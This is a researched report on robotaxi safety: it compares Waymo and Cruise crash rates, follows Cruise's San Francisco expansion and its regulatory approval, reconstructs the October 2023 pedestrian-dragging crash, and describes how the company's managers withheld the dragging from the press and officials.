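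Even after the adjustments, Waymo and human drivers differ in where and when they drive. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, against 8 percent of human crashes. Slower roads make serious injuries less likely, which favours Waymo. But 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, against 27 percent of human crashes, which suggests that Waymo did more of its driving at night, when crash rates are higher. Neither study has human mileage detailed enough to correct for these differences. Analysts also caution that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

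The results also cover only one company, and crash rates can differ between companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), for example, found a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo in San Francisco.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison of injuries, because about half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside to get hurt. Jang estimates that this explains 42 percent of the difference in how often automated and human crashes injured someone. It can't explain the whole reduction, because airbags deploy in an empty Waymo too, and airbag crashes also fell by 82 percent.

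Empty miles also affect how many crashes a taxi ride causes. In California, 47.9 percent of Waymo's recent miles had no rider, so each mile with a rider requires about 1.9 miles of driving. If that share held everywhere, the 82 percent reduction per mile driven would become about 66 percent per mile with a rider. This comparison assumes that human drivers make no empty trips, which is fair for private cars but too generous to human-driven taxis.

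Many of Waymo's crashes were other people's fault. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in another five. Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* had reached a similar conclusion at 21.2 million miles. Counting crashes caused by others is still fair to the company because the human benchmark includes them too. It can also reveal whether a car brakes so strangely that people keep running into it, even if the law blames the driver behind.

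The data show no sign of that so far. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than human-driven cars, though the confidence interval just includes no difference. But both the police records and Waymo's comparison leave out vehicles that were never touched, so if a robotaxi stops abruptly and the two cars behind it collide, the crash doesn't count against the robotaxi.

Waymo also pools all its driverless miles, although its software and cars have changed over that time. It argues that splitting the record would leave too few crashes for a reliable comparison, and that researchers usually pool different versions when they study safety equipment such as automatic braking. This was a good reason when Waymo had 7 million miles of data, but it is much weaker now that the total has reached 271 million.

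Comparing two editions of Waymo's figures gives a rough estimate of how its recent software performs. The figures through December 2025 imply three serious crashes, against 38 expected of human drivers, and those through June 2026 imply three against 58. Waymo therefore had no serious crashes over roughly the latest 100 million miles, when about 20 were expected. That would support a true reduction of at least 82 percent for the recent software. But Waymo counts a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report, so some recent ones may still be missing.

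A low average crash rate can also hide a fault that no human driver would have. Suppose a software error in some unusual situation caused a serious injury once every 50 million miles. Over 271 million miles, this would add about five serious crashes to Waymo's three. The total would still be 86 percent below the human benchmark, but engineers would have good reason to fix the fault at once.

Breaking crashes down by type can reveal a weakness only if one of the types captures it. Abdel-Aty and Ding, in a 2024 study that Jang describes, matched 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to human crashes in similar conditions. The automated vehicles did better in most conditions, but their crashes were 5.25 times as frequent at dawn and dusk and about twice as frequent in turns. The turning result appears to conflict with Jang's, although the studies cover different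 vehicles and address different questions. Waymo's published categories do not separate crashes by light, so they can't show whether its cars have a weakness at dusk. They also leave out freeways, where Waymo's cars repeatedly entered construction zones.

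## Cruise's growth in San Francisco before October 2023

Cruise completed its first fully driverless ride in San Francisco in November 2021, according to its *One Million Driverless Miles* (2023). By July 2023 it was running 390 driverless cars at once across San Francisco, Austin and Phoenix. Crash statistics from that period are inconclusive about whether the cars were safer than human drivers, but city staff had a growing list of incidents in which cars had stopped in traffic or driven into emergency scenes.

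### From night rides to 390 cars

In June 2022, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) let Cruise charge for driverless rides on some San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., under *Resolution TL-19137* (2022). According to the CPUC's announcement, the cars could go no faster than 30 mph and could not carry paying passengers in heavy rain or fog. That December, Cruise asked to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour, with a top speed of 35 mph.

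Cruise grew from two driverless cars to about 160 in the year to March 2023, according to Guzman (2023). In April, its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, told General Motors' investors that 242 were running at once, according to Insider Monkey's *General Motors Company (NYSE:GM) Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). He also said Cruise was on track for $1 billion in revenue in 2025.

Vogt was more ambitious on the July call (MarketBeat, *General Motors Q2 2023 Earnings Results & Report*, 2023), promising "several times this scale within the next six months" and paid service in two or three more cities within 12 weeks. Cruise had taken 15 months to drive its first million driverless miles, about 2,200 miles a day, but drove its third million in 49 days, about 20,400 miles a day.

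Vogt told investors that Cruise grew by adding vehicles, extending the service and improving the product, and that safety was improving at the same time. In a post on its safety record, Cruise (2023) described a more cautious principle of starting with little exposure to risk and expanding after performance improved. An evidence gate follows the same principle, but Cruise did not say in the post what level of performance would have made it stop adding cars.

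### Warnings from the street

The city's transport agency, SFMTA, collected reports from emergency calls, city employees, the public and the media. Many of them appear in *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution* (2023), which SFMTA filed jointly with two other city bodies. The table also includes incidents from CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), the decision on Cruise's request, and from Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023).

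| Date | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May to December 2022 | Emergency callers reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars, most of them Cruise's | CPUC |
| June 2022 | A speeding Toyota hit a driverless Cruise that had stopped partway through a left turn; people in both cars received medical treatment | CPUC |
| 23 January 2023 | A car drove into a fire scene, and a firefighter smashed its window to make it stop | SFMTA |
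| 10 March 2023 | Two other vehicles collided while trying to pass a disabled Cruise | SFMTA |
| 21 March 2023 | Two cars drove through road-closure tape, and one became tangled in fallen power lines | SFMTA |
| 22 March 2023 | A car entered a construction zone that workers had coned off | SFMTA |
| 23 March 2023 | A car ran into the back of a city bus | Cruise |
| 19 May 2023 | A car drove through police tape into an active crime scene | SFMTA |

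The fire department had also filed 18 written reports of driverless cars interfering with its work, most of them involving Cruise.

Cruise attributed the bus collision to a prediction error. The bus was articulated, with two sections joined by a flexible middle. As the bus pulled out from a stop, the car's software detected both sections, but then the rear one hid the front one. The software predicted that the hidden front section was still moving forward and would pull the rear along with it. It kept to that prediction even as the bus slowed, so the car braked too late.

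Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release on 12 January, and the faulty software was on the road for ten weeks. Cruise's testing had missed the problem with buses slowing down ahead, even though buses are common in San Francisco. Cruise installed a correction on all 300 affected cars two days after the collision and filed the recall report on 3 April. It had already recalled its software once, after the left-turn crash, to make the cars drive more defensively.

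The city's count of incidents involving Cruise rose from about 12 a month between June and November 2022 to 58 a month in March and April 2023, mostly because Cruise's cars were driving more. Cruise's mileage figures imply roughly one report per 5,000 to 5,800 driverless miles in the earlier period and one per 4,200 in the later one. Incidents may have become somewhat more frequent per mile, people may have become more likely to report them, or both.

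### The arguments before the vote

San Francisco asked the commission to delay its decision until it had better data, or to let Cruise expand in steps. Under the second option, Cruise could not charge for driverless rides downtown or at peak hours, and could enlarge its commercial fleet only by set amounts. The city also wanted Cruise to publish figures on blocked lanes and bus delays.

The SFMTA argued that because Cruise's cars shared software, each observed mistake could count as 200 if 200 cars would all make it in the same situation. Shared software also helps Cruise, since a single update can correct every car, as one did after the bus collision. But the SFMTA's argument holds until the company corrects a fault, and Cruise's cars were still driving through tape two months after the incident with the power lines.

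Cruise replied that the commission had already settled most of these questions in earlier decisions. The DMV was responsible for judging how the cars drove, and city officials could ticket cars for parking violations. Cruise also said it had expanded gradually, starting with a limited night service. Business groups, disability organisations and others submitted 39 favourable responses. Several argued that the cars would help people who cannot drive.

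The commission largely accepted Cruise's argument about responsibility. It agreed that unplanned stops and intrusions into emergency scenes were dangerous, but its rules set no performance standard for applicants. The rules required a passenger safety plan, and the commission found Cruise's complete and reasonable. It wrote of the city's list of incidents that "these anecdotes do not represent a sufficiently robust set of facts" to change its findings.

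The incidents the commission counted in Cruise's favour were five collisions, none with injuries, under the permit for paid driverless rides. The city pointed out that Cruise had reported only 87,283 miles under that permit by February 2023, at most a tenth of its driving in the state. Five collisions over that distance is about one every 17,500 miles, which is hard to call a good record without a benchmark. The commission cited the five collisions in its May draft and again in August, although Cruise's fleet had grown by more than half between the April and July calls.

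The commission also said that none of the reported incidents had caused bodily harm. An appendix to the same decision quotes Cruise's report on the June 2022 left-turn crash, after which people in both vehicles received medical treatment.

On 10 August 2023 the commission approved both Cruise's and Waymo's requests (CPUC, 2023). *California Approves Autonomous Cars Over Local Concerns* (Ionescu, 2023) reports a 3–1 vote after six and a half hours of public comment. The commission set no limit on Cruise's fleet and said it expected the company to be "thoughtful" about how it operated.

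The vote changed less on the road than the dispute might suggest, because Cruise could already carry passengers for free in driverless cars anywhere in the city at any hour. A refusal would have left those cars on the road but given Cruise less reason to add more. The commission declined to limit the fleet because the DMV was responsible for regulating the driving. The DMV's permit did not cap the fleet either, so Cruise decided how many cars to run in San Francisco.

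About a week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency. Koopman notes that a passenger in the car was injured. The DMV then asked Cruise to cut back, and the company agreed to halve its San Francisco fleet immediately while the agency investigated, according to Fortune (2023). Earlier that month, the city's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, had complained that it was not her firefighters' job to "babysit" the cars.

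### Chen and Shladover's comparison

Jiayu Joyce Chen and Steven Shladover, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, compared crash rates within San Francisco in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*. They used reports to the state and NHTSA and excluded freeways. The table gives their counts and rates. The intervals are new calculations that assume crashes are independent.

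| Driving in San Francisco | Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's human drivers, 2020 | 2,158 | 139 million | 15.5 | 14.9 to 16.2 |
| Automated cars with safety drivers, 2020 to 2022 | 145 | 9.2 million | 15.7 | 13.3 to 18.5 |
| Waymo, driverless pilot | 14 | 994,842 | 14.1 | 7.7 to 23.6 |
| Cruise, driverless pilot | 27 | 461,045 | 58.6 | 38.6 to 85.2 |
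| Cruise, driverless deployment | 17 | 266,021 | 63.9 | 37.2 to 102.3 |

Chance can't explain the gap between the two companies' crash rates. At Waymo's rate, Cruise would have had about ten crashes over its 727,066 miles, but it had 44. However, the mileage used for Cruise's pilot rate has a serious problem. Chen and Shladover got the 27 pilot crashes by taking all of Cruise's driverless crashes in the federal reports and subtracting those under the deployment permit. They then divided that number by the miles Cruise had reported to the commission for its pilot service.

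That total excludes the many driverless miles Cruise drove under a DMV test permit. The SFMTA found 372,544 of them in the six months from June 2022, more than seven times the pilot miles Cruise reported for a nine-month period. GM Authority's *Cruise Traveled 2 Million Driverless Miles in California in 2023* (2024) suggests that the missing mileage kept growing. If those 27 crashes occurred over 1.9 million miles, Cruise's pilot crash rate was the same as Waymo's.

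The deployment figure is more reliable because its crashes and miles come from the same reports. The five collisions the commission cited give a similar rate, about 57 per million miles, but they are probably among the same 17 crashes.

Comparing either company with Uber's drivers is harder. Uber's drivers may not have reported some minor crashes, so the human rate of 15.5 is probably too low. Cruise also drove more at night, when there were fewer other road users. Chen and Shladover reasonably concluded that the samples were too small to show whether driverless cars were safer than human drivers.

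### Cruise's first million miles

Cruise claimed that over its first million driverless miles, its cars had 54 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. It later raised the figure to 65 percent in *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*, published on PR Newswire.

Cruise compared the same collision record with a different human rate in each claim. The first claim used roughly one collision per 20,000 miles, or 50 per million. The second used 64.9 per million, from Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*. Multiplying each human rate by the share of collisions left after the claimed reduction gives the rate Cruise must have counted for its own cars.

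| Type of collision | Human rate per million miles | Claimed reduction | Implied number for Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.9 | 65 percent | 23 |
| Driver or car mainly responsible | 32.5 | 94 percent | 2 |
| Meaningful risk of injury | 11.8 | 74 percent | 3 |

The originally claimed 54 percent reduction also implies 23 collisions, but Cruise lists 36 for the same million miles. It apparently left out 13 of them because its sensors had detected contacts that the equipment in the human-driven cars would have missed. Some adjustment for this is reasonable, but Cruise made it itself, and it accounts for a large part of the claimed reduction.

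The human crash rate came from sensors in ride-hail cars between 2016 and 2018. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) studied one large fleet and Virginia Tech studied a smaller one, with some cars in both. The UMTRI researchers avoided police records, which miss many minor crashes. UMTRI's fleet had 36.2 crashes per million miles and Virginia Tech's had 50.5, but a statistical model developed by Cruise combined the two rates into a higher estimate of 64.9.

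A combined rate can legitimately be higher, because each system misses crashes that the other finds. Suppose two systems monitor the same cars and each detects ten crashes, five of them the same. Each system has then found half of the other's crashes, so the true total is probably about 20. If the researchers fail to match the records for two of the five shared crashes, the estimate rises to 33. Chen and Shladover suspected an error of this kind. They also criticised the study for using a higher crash rate for the whole city than the one it had found with high confidence in a smaller area.

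Without the model or the adjustment for sensitive sensors, Cruise's 36 collisions in a million miles nearly match UMTRI's rate of 36.2. That comparison isn't quite fair to Cruise, because its sensors did detect lighter contacts, but it shows how much of the 65 percent came from Cruise's own analysis.

Injury crashes are less affected by this problem because people are more likely to report them. The city estimated that Cruise had 506 injury crashes per 100 million miles between June and November 2022, 6.3 times the national rate, based on only four crashes. The commission objected that three of the four had happened with a safety driver on board, and that crash rates are higher on city streets than the national average.

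Uber's figures provide a better benchmark because they come from the same city. About 518 of its 2,158 crashes involved an alleged injury, or 3.7 per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about three injury crashes over the city's sample of 790,000 miles, compared with Cruise's four. Over Cruise's first million driverless miles, they would have had between three and four, compared with Cruise's one, though there was an 11 percent chance that they would have had one or none. The injury data did not fully support either the city's alarm or Cruise's confidence.

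### What should have slowed the expansion

The crash data contained one warning that didn't depend on a human benchmark. Cruise listed 36 collisions in about a million driverless miles, while Waymo had 14 over almost the same distance in San Francisco. Cruise's rate was therefore about 2.6 times Waymo's, with an interval from 1.4 to 4.7. The periods differ, and Cruise may have listed light contacts that Waymo did not report. Still, the commission could have asked both companies to count collisions the same way before it approved them on the same day.

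The blocked streets and emergency scenes were a stronger reason to slow down, because such incidents become more frequent as a fleet grows. At the spring rate of one report per 4,200 miles, Cruise's July mileage would have led to about five reports a day across its cities. To keep the disruption constant, Cruise had to make its cars more reliable as fast as it added them, and the city's counts did not show that it was doing so.

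The commission was right that these counts were unsystematic, but that uncertainty favoured smaller steps, and those the city proposed would have been a fairly small burden on Cruise. The company could have kept giving free rides at peak hours and collecting evidence while it waited for permission to charge. The kind of fleet limit the city had requested came seven months later, only after a collision with a fire engine.

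The warnings were less specific than they can seem in hindsight. None of the incidents on the city's list involved a car moving off with a person underneath it, as happened in October 2023. A smaller fleet would have made such a crash less likely in any given month, but it would not have helped Cruise's engineers find the fault.

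## The crash of 2 October 2023, second by second

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car with no passengers, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries, as Koopman (2024) reports in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*.

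Most of what the public knows about those seconds comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) released Exponent's report, with many redactions, together with a law firm's report on the company's dealings with the authorities. Stanford CIS (2024) cautioned that Exponent has a reputation for working with defendants. Exponent also relied on Cruise's data and did not review the company's wider safety practices. Still, the times and speeds are probably accurate, because they come from the car's recordings and many of them reflect badly on Cruise. Koopman reached a much harsher judgement using the same figures.

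### From the green light to the final stop

The two vehicles waited side by side at a red light, with the Cruise in the right-hand lane and the Nissan to its left. After the light turned green, the woman began to cross from the cars' right to their left on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The table counts seconds from the moment the Cruise touched her. It combines Exponent's timeline with speeds that Koopman read from Exponent's graphs.

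| Seconds | What happened | What the software registered | What the Cruise did |
|---|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | The woman walked towards the junction | A pedestrian, whom it began to track | Approached the red light |
| −7.9 | She stepped into the Cruise's lane at the far crosswalk | A prediction, 0.2 seconds later, that she would cross the lane | Accelerated from about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She left the Cruise's lane and entered the Nissan's | A pedestrian, correctly tracked | Accelerated through 13.5 mph |
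| −4.8 to −4.6 | She stopped in front of the Nissan | Predicted paths consistent with a collision between her and the Nissan | Moved slightly right and kept accelerating |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking | No predicted path into the Cruise's lane | Continued at 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The Nissan carried her forward | A lost track, which returned only intermittently | Kept its speed |
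| −1.17 | She came off the Nissan | Intermittent detections | Accelerated gently through 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She landed in the Cruise's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Intermittent detections | Continued at 18.4 mph |
| −0.41 | She lay in the lane | An imminent collision | Kept accelerating |
| −0.25 | She lay in the lane | Occupied space ahead | Began braking and steering right, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hit her | A side impact | Hit her at 18.6 mph |
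| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her | No pedestrian track | Kept braking |
| 1.78 | She lay under the car | No pedestrian track | Stopped |
| 1.83 | The dragging began | Her legs, briefly, without identifying them | Moved off to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | Her body resisted the car's motion | A loss of traction | Kept going |
| 5.8 | The dragging continued | A mismatch in wheel rotation | Began its final stop |
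| 8.8 | The car came to rest with a rear wheel on her legs | A degraded state | Stopped |

### Why it braked so late

Cruise's software predicted where the woman and the Nissan would go, then checked whether either would cross the Cruise car's planned path, but not whether they would hit each other. Neither predicted path led into the Cruise car's lane, so it had no programmed reason to slow down. According to Koopman, Cruise staff later called the idea of following a pedestrian through such a collision "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Although the exact sequence was unusual, a person who stops in front of a moving car is in obvious danger, and a crash in the next lane can easily send someone sideways.

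The software began to lose track of the pedestrian about a second after the Nissan hit her. She had gone onto the Nissan's hood and then its roof, so she probably no longer resembled a walking person. The software last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The car started braking because its sensors detected something in the road ahead.

Koopman says that fallback went right, but criticises Cruise for losing the earlier information. The software had tracked her for 36 seconds, and the car's cameras had recorded the Nissan hitting her a few feet away. A pedestrian who then vanishes from view is almost certainly still nearby. Even if the software could not work out where she had gone, a rule to slow down whenever it lost a pedestrian that close might have helped.

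The car slowed by only 0.5 mph before it hit her, and did not brake hard until afterwards. Cruise later wrote in its recall report that the car "braked aggressively but still made contact", which misleadingly suggests that the hard braking came first.

### Why it moved off again

After a collision, the software estimated the severity from the type of object and the place of impact. For the most dangerous collisions, the car would make an emergency stop. For others, it would move to the outermost lane and stop there.

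Cruise had designed this part of the software to treat anything other than a large object or motor vehicle as a person, so Exponent concluded that the failure to identify the woman did not cause the car to move off. The car moved off because the software misjudged where it had hit her. The software worked out the location from object tracks recorded just before contact, when the car's body blocked most of the lidar's view of her. Only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, remained visible, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her.

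The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact. That may be reasonable after a van scrapes the door, since it gets the car out of traffic. Pulling over is much riskier after the car hits a person, even if the impact really was on the side, because someone who falls beside a car may end up close to its rear wheels.

A second error, in Cruise's map, also contributed to the dragging. The car had stopped in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to take it, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane and the software rejected the spot. Carrier Management (2024) called this a "location error", but by Exponent's account the mistake was in the map, not in the car's estimate of its position. With a correct map, the car would presumably have stayed still despite misclassifying the impact. Koopman argues that maps will always contain some errors, so a company can't rely on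 a correct one to prevent a car from dragging someone.

Exponent found no broken sensor, computer or actuator that contributed to the crash. The failures came from limits in the design, which engineers can easily miss if they look only for malfunctions.

Cruise designed the pull-over manoeuvre to bring a car to a minimal risk condition away from traffic. In this case the car had already stopped, and staying there would have been much safer for the woman than any further movement. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until the location of every vulnerable person nearby is known, including anyone underneath it.

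Koopman also suggests that criticism of robotaxis blocking San Francisco's streets may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move soon after a crash. The published reports contain no direct evidence for this, but it is plausible. If so, Cruise struck the wrong balance, because moving unnecessarily can maim or kill someone, whereas waiting usually delays traffic by only a few minutes.

### Why wheel slip ended the dragging

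The woman's body was resisting the car's motion, so its wheels no longer turned at the same rate. Traction control responded 3.8 seconds after the impact, but the car kept going. Two seconds later, the accumulated difference between the left rear wheel and the others put the software into a "degraded state", Cruise's term for a reduced ability to drive safely. The car then stopped because the software had detected a possible vehicle malfunction.

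A wide-angle camera on the car's left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact to the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but never tracked them or identified them as part of a person. If her body had offered less resistance, the wheels might have turned normally and the car kept going. Cruise had programmed its cars to look for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet or a full block, so the car might have dragged her at least five times as far as it did.

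Exponent describes the final stop as immediate, but it took three seconds. Koopman explains that the car's degraded state called for a gradual stop. Even from its top speed of 7.7 mph, the car could have stopped in about three-quarters of a second by braking as hard as it had after the first impact. Braking that hard would have been justified if the system had recognised that a person was under the car.

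### Whether the first impact was avoidable

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided hitting the woman, and that the Cruise car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Cruise made a similar claim about human drivers in prepared answers quoted by The Autopian. It also said the car "detected the pedestrian at all times", which is at best misleading, because the software had repeatedly lost track of her.

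Koopman replies that physics did not prevent the car from stopping in time. He cites Exponent's own calculation that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have avoided the pedestrian completely, even allowing for the delay before the brakes take effect. He is right about the physics, but she landed in the lane at that same moment, so the software would have had no time to recognise her and decide to brake unless it had reacted to an earlier warning.

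| Warning | Seconds before contact | Time left to begin braking |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted paths suggest that the Nissan may hit her | 4.8 | 4.0 seconds |
| She stops in the Nissan's lane | 4.7 | 3.9 seconds |
| The Nissan hits her | 2.9 | 2.1 seconds |
| She comes off the Nissan | 1.17 | 0.39 seconds |
| She lands in the Cruise's lane | 0.78 | None |

Exponent assumed that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for an expected one. It also allowed for drivers who did not see the Nissan's collision because of glare or the pillar beside the windscreen.

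On those assumptions, a driver who waited until she landed to react could not have braked in time. A driver who responded to the Nissan's collision in 2 seconds would have braked 0.9 seconds before contact, which was early enough by Exponent's calculation, but one who took 2.5 seconds would have braked too late. Exponent's conclusion therefore holds for much of its assumed range of drivers, but not for the quickest.

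Koopman expects a driver to anticipate more and a computer to react faster. For software, 2.1 seconds is a long time. He objects that Exponent changes its standard of comparison. Exponent accepts the car's confidence in its predictions when the car accelerates towards a pedestrian, but compares the car with a human when it reacts late. The objection is fair, since companies often cite faster reactions as a reason to replace human drivers.

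Koopman also criticises the car for more than doubling its speed while the woman was crossing its lane. California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care, and to slow down or take other action as necessary for the pedestrian's safety. He thinks the car may have broken this rule, but that is debatable because she had a red signal and cleared the lane before the car arrived.

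His case for more caution is stronger than the legal one. If the car had held its speed at 13.5 mph once she left its lane, it would have been about 13 metres from the point of contact when she landed, instead of 6.55, by a rough calculation from the published speeds. It would then have had about 1.5 seconds to begin braking, which is enough even for many human drivers. Most people with a green light and a clear lane might have accelerated anyway, but a woman stranded in traffic beside that lane was a good reason not to.

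Exponent accepts that even a late reaction could have reduced the harm, but did not calculate by how much. If the brakes took a quarter of a second to take effect and then slowed the car just hard enough to fit Exponent's 0.78-second limit, a braking command half a second before contact would have reduced the impact speed from 18.6 to about 14 mph.

### The November recall

On 2 November 2023, Cruise recalled all 950 systems with the collision detection software for its driverless cars. The software had a defect that might make a car pull over when it should stay still, particularly after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. The recall covered software from 26 October 2021 to 26 October 2023. That period includes Cruise's first fully driverless ride, so the defect was probably present throughout its driverless service.

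Cruise's remedy was a software update that, it said, would have kept the car stationary after the collision on 2 October. Cruise installed the update on its supervised test fleet and promised to do the same for its driverless cars before they returned to service. The recall report describes no change to how the software predicts collisions between other road users, tracks a pedestrian after one, or corrects map errors. The update addressed the dragging, but a car with only that update could still have hit the woman at the same speed.

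Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles because of this fault. At the pace it reported in July 2023, about 20,400 driverless miles a day, that would be once every 16 months to 13 years. If the fleet drove five times as many miles, roughly the scale of expansion Cruise had been planning, it would be once every 3 months to 2.7 years.

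The day after the crash, engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a repair. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data didn't justify it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". They had no estimate yet of how often such a crash could recur, because Cruise didn't finish the necessary review until 23 October. The eventual estimate suggested that another such collision was unlikely within those three weeks, but nobody at Cruise could have known that on 3 October.

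### Which test could have revealed the fault

More driving would have been a poor way to find the fault. Cruise had driven a little over five million miles. If the fault caused a dangerous collision once every 10 million miles, Cruise had about a 39 percent chance of encountering at least one over that distance. If it caused one every 100 million miles, the chance was about 5 percent. Road testing could also have revealed the fault by injuring someone.

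A track test would have been safer and much more direct. Engineers could have laid a soft mannequin in front of the car, made the car hit it at low speed, and checked whether the car then stayed still. They would have needed to vary the mannequin's position, since the error on 2 October depended on a raised leg visible to one side. They could also have mislabelled the lane edge on the map to check whether the car still stayed put.

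Engineers could have thought of this test without imagining the Nissan, because people end up on the road for many other reasons, including falls and drunkenness. Hazard analysis could also have led them to it. They could have started from the outcome "the car moves with a person underneath" and asked what the software needs to establish before moving after a collision.

Simulation could have covered many more positions if it reproduced how the car's body blocks its sensors. After the crash, Cruise ran extensive simulations and reviewed old driving data to find out when the fault could recur. This took about three weeks, which would have been a modest delay before the first driverless ride, though engineers had a much clearer idea of what to look for after the crash.

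A test of collision avoidance alone could easily have missed the problem. For example, a car could do well on both measures in Waymo's collision-avoidance test and still drive off with a person underneath it.

### A safety driver, or a wait

An attentive safety driver would almost certainly have prevented most of the dragging. Using Exponent's response times for an expected hazard, a driver who reacted only when the woman landed in the lane would have braked 0.3 to 0.8 seconds after the impact, at least a second before the car moved off. With the slower times for an unexpected hazard, the driver would have braked after 1.2 to 2.2 seconds. The slowest response would have let the car move for about 0.4 seconds, compared with the seven seconds it actually took to stop for good.

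Preventing the first impact would have been harder, because the driver would have had to react to the woman's position in traffic or to the Nissan hitting her. Koopman thinks a safety driver could arguably have prevented it, and concludes that Cruise probably removed safety drivers too early. How much a safety driver helps depends on how attentive they are, as Uber's crash in Tempe showed. Still, even a distracted driver would probably have noticed the impact and had some chance of stopping the car before it went 20 feet.

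Even with no one in the car, waiting for remote confirmation before pulling over could also have prevented the dragging. Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected within about five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Interview notes record one of them saying that "you could see and hear the bumps." The car stopped less than nine seconds after the impact, and the video was apparently slightly delayed, so the assistants had very little time to understand what was happening and intervene.

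If the software had kept the car stopped until an operator approved further movement, they would have had that time. But Cruise's remote staff first described the crash as a minor collision, and an operator anxious to clear the lane might still have approved the pull-over. The rule would have to keep the car still until someone had confirmed, from the cameras or by asking people at the scene, that nobody was underneath.

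Emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after the crash and asked the remote staff to keep the car where it was. The car blocked the same lane it would have blocked by waiting for them.

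## What Cruise told the authorities, and how its permission was withdrawn

California's DMV learned from another government agency, not from Cruise, that the car had dragged the woman. On 24 October 2023, three weeks after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's permission to run driverless cars. Most of the public record of those weeks comes from a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise filed with the utilities commission (CPUC) in January 2024.

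### What Cruise knew by breakfast

Cruise's field staff began arriving within 15 minutes of the crash. One contractor saw blood and pieces of skin two to three car lengths from where the car had finally stopped, and photographed the trail. Someone told him to bring his phone to Cruise's offices instead of posting the pictures on the usual internal channel. He thought this was to protect the woman's privacy. Two remote assistants in Arizona had also noticed the bumps or the car pulling over, but Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that managers heard about the dragging that night.

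Managers were mostly concerned with the news coverage. Early reports blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, partly because the fire department's statement did the same. Cruise had a 14-second video showing the Nissan hitting the woman first, but it ended before the dragging. Shortly after midnight, communications staff drafted a line for reporters that they didn't yet know was wrong, saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

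A 45-second video that included the dragging was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until 6:28. Meanwhile, Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, looked at data from the remote assistance centre. At 3:45 a.m. he told an internal channel with 77 members that the car had stopped and then driven another one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under it at the time, and Wood said he believed so.

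More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. crisis meeting where staff discussed the dragging. At 6:45 senior leaders considered correcting Cruise's public statement but decided not to. One employee summarised their position as "leaning towards not sharing unless we're backed into a corner".

Cruise's communications staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line that afternoon, along with a video that ended at the impact. Outlets including CNBC and ABC News published the claim. On 5 October, a Forbes reporter who had heard about the dragging from Aaron Peskin, the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, asked Cruise about it. Cruise chose not to answer, and Forbes published the story the next day. Cruise did not remove the false line from its talking points until 13 October.

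Smith argues in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Cruise misled the public and at some point began doing so intentionally. The timeline supports him. Cruise's line to the press was an honest mistake when staff wrote it, but by 7 a.m. senior communications staff knew that the car had moved again, and their team kept using the line. The vice president for communications later defended the silence by saying that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press", although the company was already giving the press false information.

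### The briefings of 3 October

Cruise briefed officials five times that day. It usually summarised the crash, played the video and waited for questions, an approach employees described as letting the video speak for itself.

| Officials | What they saw of the video | Whether anyone discussed the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, about 10 a.m. | Two showings over a poor connection | No, though Cruise says the mayor's adviser noticed the car move again |
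| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | Two or three interrupted showings | No |
| California DMV and Highway Patrol, 11:30 a.m. | Disputed | No |
| CPUC, by phone, about 12:30 p.m. | Nothing | No |
| City transport agency, police and fire department, 3:30 p.m. | The whole video, up to six times | Yes, after officials asked why the car had moved |

Wood was playing the video from his home computer, and it kept freezing or going blank. At the NHTSA meeting he also paused it after the impact to take questions and did not restart it.

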